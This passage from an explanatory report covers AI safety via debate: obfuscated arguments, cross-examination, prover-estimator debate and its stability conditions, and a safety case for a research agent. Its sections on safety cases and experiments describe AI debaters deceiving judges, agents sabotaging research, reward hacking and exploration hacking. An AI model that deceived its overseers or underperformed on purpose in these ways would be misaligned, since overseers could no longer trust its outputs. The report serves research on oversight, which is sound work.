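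Whatever the judge does in this situation carries a risk. Trusting every argument in which nobody can name a false step lets obfuscated arguments win. Rejecting an argument whenever an opponent alleges a hidden flaw makes honest debaters lose with long, sound arguments. (The later protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues and of Li and colleagues accept more of the second risk, by turning down arguments that small errors could overturn.)

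### Human debates about physics

Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI came across these problems in debates between people in 2019 and 2020. They used short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. Both debaters understood the physics, but only one honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

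The first debates had few rules and did not work reliably, even when capable judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters avoided questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The researchers then added structure. In one version, each side made two to four claims in at most 250 characters, raised objections to the other side's claims, and continued with one disputed objection.

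This made evasion harder, but debaters could still obfuscate. Barnes noticed this while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was confident that, without friction, both would squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue for a difference using Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, and she could not find the mistake in that argument. Barnes and colleagues considered letting the simpler argument win, but they wanted judges to settle one narrow point, because weighing two large arguments seemed less likely to work in fields the judge does not understand.

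Barnes and Christiano concluded that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. The honest arguments were no easier to recognise. Two that they published each had around 30 claims, even with less than half of the tree written out. The largest disagreement at any leaf was between near certainty and 96%, and judges would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a leaf to side with the honest debater.

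This is good evidence that the problem can arise without anyone setting out to study it. It is weaker evidence of how often the problem would arise, because the researchers tested the rules mostly among themselves and had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. They cautiously concluded that a judge may be able to trust only arguments short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not matter.

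### Premises that change meaning

A debater can also win with a false claim when both sides know what is wrong with it. Suppose Alice says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She claims three are between 0 and 5 and two are between 5 and 10. If Bob disputes the first range, she lists 2, 3 and 5, and if he disputes the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each answer is right on one reading of "between", and a judge who sees only one of them never learns that she counted 5 twice.

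Barnes and colleagues found this happening in their physics debates. One debate was about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

| What "the iceberg" means | "Its displacement increases" | "If its displacement increases, the water spills over" |
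|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | True | False |
| The ice and the air | False | True |

Each reading makes one of the two claims false. But the dishonest debater could wait to see which claim his opponent disputed and then choose the reading that made that claim true. The honest debater could try to explain the switch to the judge, but he had to describe both branches in very little space, and this did not work reliably. Punishing every ambiguous statement wouldn't help, because honest debaters also have to be brief and so can be ambiguous too.

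After hearing the challenge, the iceberg debater changes the set of states in which his statement is true. This departs further from fixed meaning than the pianist's evidence did, since a piece proved the same thing at both venues and each venue set its rules before she played. Hard evidence combines by intersection only if each T(e) stays the same throughout.

### Cross-examination and answers without context

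Barnes and colleagues' remedy is cross-examination. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater, which the opponent can question later. Because the copy has no record of the debate after that statement, it cannot choose a meaning to suit the branch the debate took.

In the iceberg debate, Bob could ask such a copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air before deciding what to dispute. If the copies consistently say it means the ice alone, he disputes the claim that the water spills over. If they include the air, he disputes the claim that the displacement increases. If they disagree with each other, he can quote the contradiction to the judge. If each copy picked one of the two readings at random, the chance that ten copies would all give the same answer is 1 in 512.

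The judge reads only the answers a debater quotes, so cross-examination takes little of the judge's time. Barnes and Christiano report that, for debaters with unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

Human debaters cannot be copied, so Barnes and colleagues suggested having them play in teams of two. A teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement would also answer the question, and a telling difference between the two answers could lose the team the debate. Barnes and colleagues had not tried this when they described it. They also suspected that the game for AI systems might have no equilibrium, because a debater would want to be unpredictable to its opponent while giving the same answers as its own copies.

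Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a related safeguard at the leaves of the tree. In the last round of their protocol, a version of Alice with no record of the debate supplies the part of the proof that the judge will check, so that part cannot depend on the path that led to the question. However, the question then has to be clear on its own, and Barnes and colleagues warn that taking a small piece of an argument out of context is likely to make it more ambiguous.

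Neither remedy exposes an obfuscated argument. Every copy of Alice would say that no range contains a factor of N, and questioning them would not reveal which range contains one.

### Experiments with AI models and divided arguments

In an early trial of factored cognition, Ought (2020) tested whether people could evaluate an argument when each of them saw only one step. The arguments were short and supported claims about film reviews, but participants did not see the reviews. Without a supporting argument, their judgements of the main claims were no better than chance. With one or two levels of argument they did better, because they noticed implausible steps in some of the arguments for false claims. Ought described the analysis as exploratory. Arguments this shallow have few steps where a flaw could be hidden, so the result does not show that people could find one in a tree with a thousand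 leaves.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the problem of obfuscated arguments as an area of active research and says that an honest opponent of such an argument can do no better than guess at random.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to debate by splitting claims into subclaims. One model split a claim and chose which subclaims to pursue, and a second estimated how likely each subclaim was to be true. The questions were about passages often several thousand words long, and a stronger model judged the leaves. When the models had 1 billion parameters, the second model's accuracy stayed around 60% over as many as 100 rounds of training. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did not learn reliably either.

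In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support, and the second model gave probabilities near 50% even though it had the passage. Guan and Hou did not plant hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. Their models failed at two earlier requirements: producing subclaims that entail the claim, and judging whether those subclaims are true. The models were very small by 2026 standards, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models.

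Stronger models can find flaws in complete solutions. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had one model propose a solution to a problem in programming, logic or mathematics. A second model, the critic, could agree or object, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In comparison trials, the judge heard only from the proposer. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and give equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions.

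| Task | Debaters and judge | Proposer only | Critic's opening statement | Critic with rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The critic helped mainly by giving the stronger judges concrete reasons to reject wrong solutions, such as a test case on which a program failed. Rebuttals added almost nothing. This suggests that the critic could usually see the flaw at once, which an obfuscated argument prevents.

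The judges also relied heavily on the critic. In the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues think the judges probably often just endorsed the critic's verdict, despite instructions to check the solution themselves. Such a judge would be a poor safeguard against a critic that falsely claimed a sound argument had a hidden flaw.

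Training can make a judge's mistakes matter more, because the debaters learn to exploit them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that when Google DeepMind trained a single model to earn high scores from a judge model on mathematics problems, the scores kept rising while the model's accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate could reduce this effect. But neither these experiments nor those of Elasky and colleagues tested whether an honest debater can win when neither side can locate the flaw. Guan and Hou propose testing this with deep argument trees that contain known hidden flaws and have some branches that are much harder to check than others.

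## Debate protocols built to withstand hidden flaws

An obfuscated argument succeeds because the honest debater has to name a false step that he cannot find. One remedy is to make his opponent write out her argument in enough detail that he can find any false step by reading it. Another is to let him estimate how likely each step is to be false instead of naming one.

### Writing out the whole argument

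Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras follow the first approach in what they call doubly-efficient debate. Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If people's answers are consistent, then for an argument of T steps an honest debater is sure to win with computing time of order T log T, and the judge needs only a fixed number of human answers.

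Bob can go through the steps one by one, so a flaw cannot stay hidden. In the prime-number example, Alice would have to write out a division for every possible factor. RSA-2048 has up to 2^1024 of them, so she could never finish.

Alice's transcript resembles what Lipman and Seppi call a full report, a single disclosure that proves everything the sender could prove, though the comparison is this report's own. Any valid argument for a false claim contains a step that would fail inspection. But anyone can write such an argument, so the transcript alone is cheap talk. It becomes informative because Alice commits to every step before Bob chooses one, and Bob can check them all.

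The drawback is that somebody has to write everything down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that an AI programmer would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. If Alice wrote out a whole argument tree, the judge would still need only one human judgement, but Li and colleagues note that the debate would take time of order q^d, where d is the number of successive splits and q is the number of subclaims in each split.

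Human judgement also varies, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras limit how sensitive the final answer can be to the human answers. They call a computation K-Lipschitz if shifting the chance of a "yes" to every human question by at most δ shifts the chance of a final "yes" by at most Kδ. The number of human answers the judge needs then grows with K². If the conclusion requires all T judgements to be favourable, K can be close to T, and debate then doesn't reduce the number of human answers needed.

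The constants in this version are impractical outside a proof. Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question.

An honest debater may also have several accurate ways to argue. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that the debater can choose among them to convey information unrelated to the question and still win.

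### The rules of prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to keep the short path through an argument tree without requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. The rules use ρ, the bound on how much small errors about subclaims can change the verdict on the claim those subclaims support.

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. On average, Alice receives 1/ρ^(d+1) times the probability that Bob gave to her answer.
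2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to them.
3. These probabilities imply a new probability for the current claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice predicted, she receives the difference times that round's stake. If it differs in the other direction, she pays that amount.
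4. Alice picks a subclaim to pursue, and Bob's probability for it carries over to the next round.
5. After d splits, the judge answers the question at the leaf. Alice receives the gap between this answer and Bob's probability if she predicted its direction, and pays it if she predicted the opposite.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stake is 1/ρ^d at the first split and grows by a factor of ρ each round, until it reaches 1 at the leaf.

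An example worked out for this report shows why the stakes have to grow. Suppose a claim is true if both its subclaims are true, and the judge can check either one. Then ρ is 2 and d is 1, so the three stakes are 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Suppose also that both subclaims are true and Alice is honest.

| Bob's estimates | Opening reward | Consistency reward | Reward at the leaf | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
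| The claim and both subclaims are certainly true | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The claim is certainly false, but both subclaims are certainly true | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The claim is certainly false, and one subclaim is false, with even odds on which | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Bob does best by telling the truth. If every stake were 1, the totals would be 1, 1 and 0.5, and he would prefer the lie in the last row. That lie splits one large error into two half the size, and Alice can pursue only one of them. Doubling the stake makes up for the smaller error.

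### What happens to an obfuscated argument

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number N is prime because none of ten ranges contains a factor. Bob runs the Miller–Rabin test and gives her claim a probability of zero, so she earns nothing at the opening. He does not know which range contains a factor, so he says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one.

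Each range then has a 90% chance of being free of factors, but the chance that all ten are free is zero. That zero matches Bob's first estimate, so Alice earns nothing from the consistency check either. She picks a range at random, and it probably contains no factor, so Bob's estimate is probably off by 1/10, or 1/q. When she splits that range into ten, he gives each part a 99% chance of being free of factors. If she picks one of those parts at random, his error is probably only 1/100, or 1/q².

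If the judge checks that part, Alice can say that 99% was too low. She gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining one, so her average gain is zero. She can gain on average only if she knows more about where the factor is than Bob's probabilities reflect.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that work about this well. They start with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. If some simple test, using Alice's own abilities, can tell his estimates from the correct answers on average, they adjust his estimates to weaken that test. They repeat this until no such test gives Alice an advantage greater than a small number δ. This takes at most about 2^q/δ² adjustments, so Bob's resulting strategy is not too large.

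Nobody can carry out this construction, because each adjustment requires knowing the correct answers. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but training still has to find him.

### The theorem and its costs

The main theorem makes two promises about questions drawn from some distribution.

- **Completeness:** Suppose that, on nearly all questions, Alice can split the claim into a ρ-stable tree and knows every answer in it. Then she has an honest strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average on each of those questions, whatever Bob does.
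- **Soundness:** For every strategy Alice might use and every η above zero, Bob has a reply that limits her average earnings to P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly. His reply is a circuit with a size of order q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question and each gate may consult Alice's strategy.

An Alice who always lies therefore earns at most η. Developers could use her average payoff to tell whether training had worked, but they could learn little from the payoff of a single debate.

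Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the theorem to show that honesty is rewarded in equilibrium when Alice commits to a strategy before Bob responds. Suppose Alice's tree is unstable on at most a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, and she doesn't know the tree's answers on at most the same share. Then she answers more than a share 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. With three splits, ρ = 4 and ε = 1%, this guarantees more than 95% accuracy, but each condition may fail on at most one question in 25,600.

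The size of Bob's circuit is also a serious limitation. He has to consider all 2^q combinations of answers, so the factor q·2^(3q) is 128 for two subclaims but about 11 billion for ten. To separate honest from dishonest play, η has to be smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1), so the factor 1/η² grows with depth at least as fast as ρ^(2d). The full tree has q^d leaves, so Bob's circuit grows more slowly than the tree only if ρ² is less than q.

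For example, a tree that splits each claim into nine subclaims over three levels has only 729 leaves. If the correct answers at each split favour one side by six to three, ρ is 3. With ε = 1%, the formula then gives a circuit size of about 7 × 10^17 times n, before any constant factor. This is an upper limit from a proof, and a trained model might need far less, but the theorem cannot yet show that debates of this size would be practical.

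### Why true arguments have to be stable

Bob's answer to the obfuscated argument would work just as well against a true one. Suppose N is prime, Alice honestly says that none of the ten ranges contains a factor, and the rules set ρ at 4. There are two splits, so a truthful Bob would give her 1/64, or about 0.016.

A dishonest Bob can instead give the claim a probability of zero, each range 90% and each smaller range 99%. His estimates are consistent, so Alice earns nothing until the judge confirms that the last range has no factor. She then receives 0.01, less than she would have earned from a truthful Bob. Bob therefore does better by lying, because this argument has a ρ of 10 and the stakes grew by a factor of only 4.

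That is why completeness requires stability. When small errors about the subclaims cannot overturn the claim, Bob has to make a large error about some subclaim to overturn it, and Alice can pursue that error. Soundness does not require stability, because Bob's estimates limit what a dishonest Alice can earn no matter how fragile her argument is.

The protocol thus rejects some true arguments in order to reject false ones of the same form. But Alice needs only one stable argument, and she may be able to find one. In the prime number example, someone could draw 40 random bases for the Miller–Rabin test, and Alice could claim that N passes for most of them. A prime passes for all 40, so half of the results would have to be wrong to overturn her claim, which makes ρ equal to 2. If N were not prime, it would pass for most of the bases in fewer than one in a thousand such draws of 40.

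Many true claims may have no such alternative. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Beth Barnes wrote that the protocol does not solve the original examples of obfuscation. She had always seen the difficulty as how to accept honest arguments that resemble obfuscated ones. She would like a protocol that could recognise when the debaters would have known which branch contained a flaw if there had been one.

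In the same discussion, Geoffrey Irving stressed that Bob must have access to whatever Alice knows. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may find arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

### An error in the first version

The first version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and joined the paper as authors. The corrected definition of stability limits errors in each subclaim's marginal, or overall, probability, instead of its conditional probability given the answers to other subclaims.

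In the vote among 600 drug studies, 100 of the 400 favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, regardless of which earlier ones were wrong, the chance that 100 or more are wrong is about 1%. If each has a 20% chance overall but their errors can be correlated, that chance can be as high as 80%.

The 2025 summary gave an example in which Bob is 90% sure of each subclaim and should therefore be 95% sure of the claim. The corrected definition cannot guarantee this increase, because if all the subclaims fail together 10% of the time, the claim can also fail 10% of the time, however many subclaims support it. Brown-Cohen and Irving had relied on independent evidence to produce stable arguments, but they acknowledged that a human judge might not be able to tell whether the evidence was independent.

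### The cost for formal proofs

The theorem also shows how much work it would take to debate a formal proof, the extreme case of an unstable argument. The following calculation is this report's own derivation from it.

Repeatedly halving a proof of T steps gives ρ = 2 and d = log₂ T, so an honest Alice is guaranteed 1/ρ^(d+1) = 1/(2T).

| Steps in the proof | Splits | Guaranteed reward for honesty |
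|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 1 in 2,048 |
| About 1 million | 20 | 1 in about 2 million |
| About 1 billion | 30 | 1 in about 2 billion |

The advantage of honesty over lying thus shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs about ρ^d debates, here about T, to produce a useful signal. Bob's circuit grows even faster, by at least a factor of T². Splitting the proof into more parts at a time does not help, because ρ rises with the number of parts and ρ^d still equals T. Debating a proof therefore takes at least as much work as checking every step.

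Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, which would make a large difference to the guaranteed reward. If one branch of a debate rested on a proof of 1,024 steps, debating the proof would add ten splits and reduce the guaranteed reward by a factor of 1,024. With Lean, the branch would become a single leaf that a computer can check.

Someone still has to write the whole proof, as in doubly-efficient debate, but no person has to read it. People must judge only whether the formal statement means the same as the original claim. A debater could exploit a bad translation, so the debate may still need a leaf about the translation.

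Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that important questions can be divided into exact ones, which depend on every step, and uncertain ones, which rest on plenty of evidence. Some questions do not fit this division. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced their method with the example of legal contracts, where a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A contract's soundness can depend on every clause, and each clause requires human judgement, so the claim that a contract is sound is fragile and Lean cannot settle it.

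### Choosing a subclaim at random

Li and colleagues use simpler rules to obtain their stronger guarantee, which holds on each question and not only on average. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob calculates how sensitive the verdict is to errors in those answers, and Alice loses at once if that sensitivity exceeds ρ. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, and they continue with that subclaim until the judge checks a leaf.

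Bob picks a subclaim at random, with the odds set so that any set of errors large enough to change the verdict has at least a 1/ρ chance of containing it. If Alice says two thirds of the published papers support her, he picks one of the papers she counted, each with equal probability. If she is wrong about the majority, at least a quarter of those papers do not support her. If she says 50 of 99 papers support her, a single error could change the result, so she loses unless ρ is at least 50.

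Bob has to understand how the subclaims fit together, but he does not need to know which of them are false. Each debate exposes a false original claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d, and repeating the debate raises the chance of catching it. If the judge makes no mistakes, an honest Alice with a stable argument always wins.

With three levels and ρ = 4, about 293 debates are enough to catch a false claim with 99% probability. If each split has 30 subclaims, the tree has 27,000 leaves, so the judge saves a great deal of work. For a proof of 1,024 steps, the same confidence takes about 4,700 debates, which is more than four times as many checks as the judge would make by reading each step once.

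Repetition also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful to an honest Alice. If the judge wrongly rejects a true leaf 0.1% of the time, independently in each debate, Alice has about a 25% chance of losing at least one of the 293 debates. A practical version would have to tolerate a few losses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether stability is necessary. Li and colleagues partly answer this with their lower bound, which shows that no protocol that learns about the leaves only by asking for human judgements can do much better. Chen and colleagues arrived at a similar condition without using debate. They show that a judge can efficiently check a single AI system's work if the result would hold even if a small share of the human answers were wrong.

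Li and colleagues suggest that a protocol might get past this limit by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. It might also avoid treating human judgement as a black box, but they doubt that anyone could describe that judgement precisely enough to use the classical methods for checking computer programs.

### Debate in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, and then sends out a report. The main danger they consider is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by producing false results.

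The company would train the agent through debate and then have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers in nearly all cases.
3. Continued training keeps its error rate low while the company uses it.
4. The few remaining errors cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The protocol's theorem mainly supports the second claim. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that explores every branch of the argument tree and asks a judge about each one. They need to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that these answers are true even with small errors. Showing that the answers are true requires stability, and they leave the space for this evidence blank because they do not yet know how to support it.

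They argue that a lack of stability would make the system less useful but not less safe, because the protocol would return no answer to unstable questions. They wrote their sketch before the error in the protocol's first version was found, but the corrected theorem still supports this distinction. How much it matters depends on how many useful research questions are unstable.

Several problems remain even if the arguments are stable. Debaters could use the same term differently in different branches, and prover-estimator debate does not prevent this. Human judges may share biases that training teaches the debaters to exploit. An agent might also deliberately avoid certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call for guarantees against this "exploration hacking" but say nobody knows how to provide them.

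They add a check on the agent's final report. The company would use the report only if it passed all of several debates. They still conclude that current techniques cannot support a strong case.

### Tests with language models

Guan and Hou trained small models to debate in what they describe as the first complete test of the prover-estimator protocol. As the theory recommends, they updated the estimator more often than the prover, five times for each prover update. But they trained the estimator to match a stronger model's labels for the subclaims instead of rewarding it for beating the prover, which changed the zero-sum game that the theorem describes.

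The prover's average reward stayed negative or close to zero, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between what the game rewards in theory and what models learn from it in practice. They say the result does not refute the protocol, and they list shallow trees and unreliable labels among the limitations.

Their results show that incentives that are sound in theory may give a model too weak a signal to learn from. The results cannot show what would happen after successful training, because the prover hardly learned to play. Guan and Hou recommend first training an estimator on clean, well-formed subclaims until its probabilities are reliable, and only then letting a prover try to exploit it.
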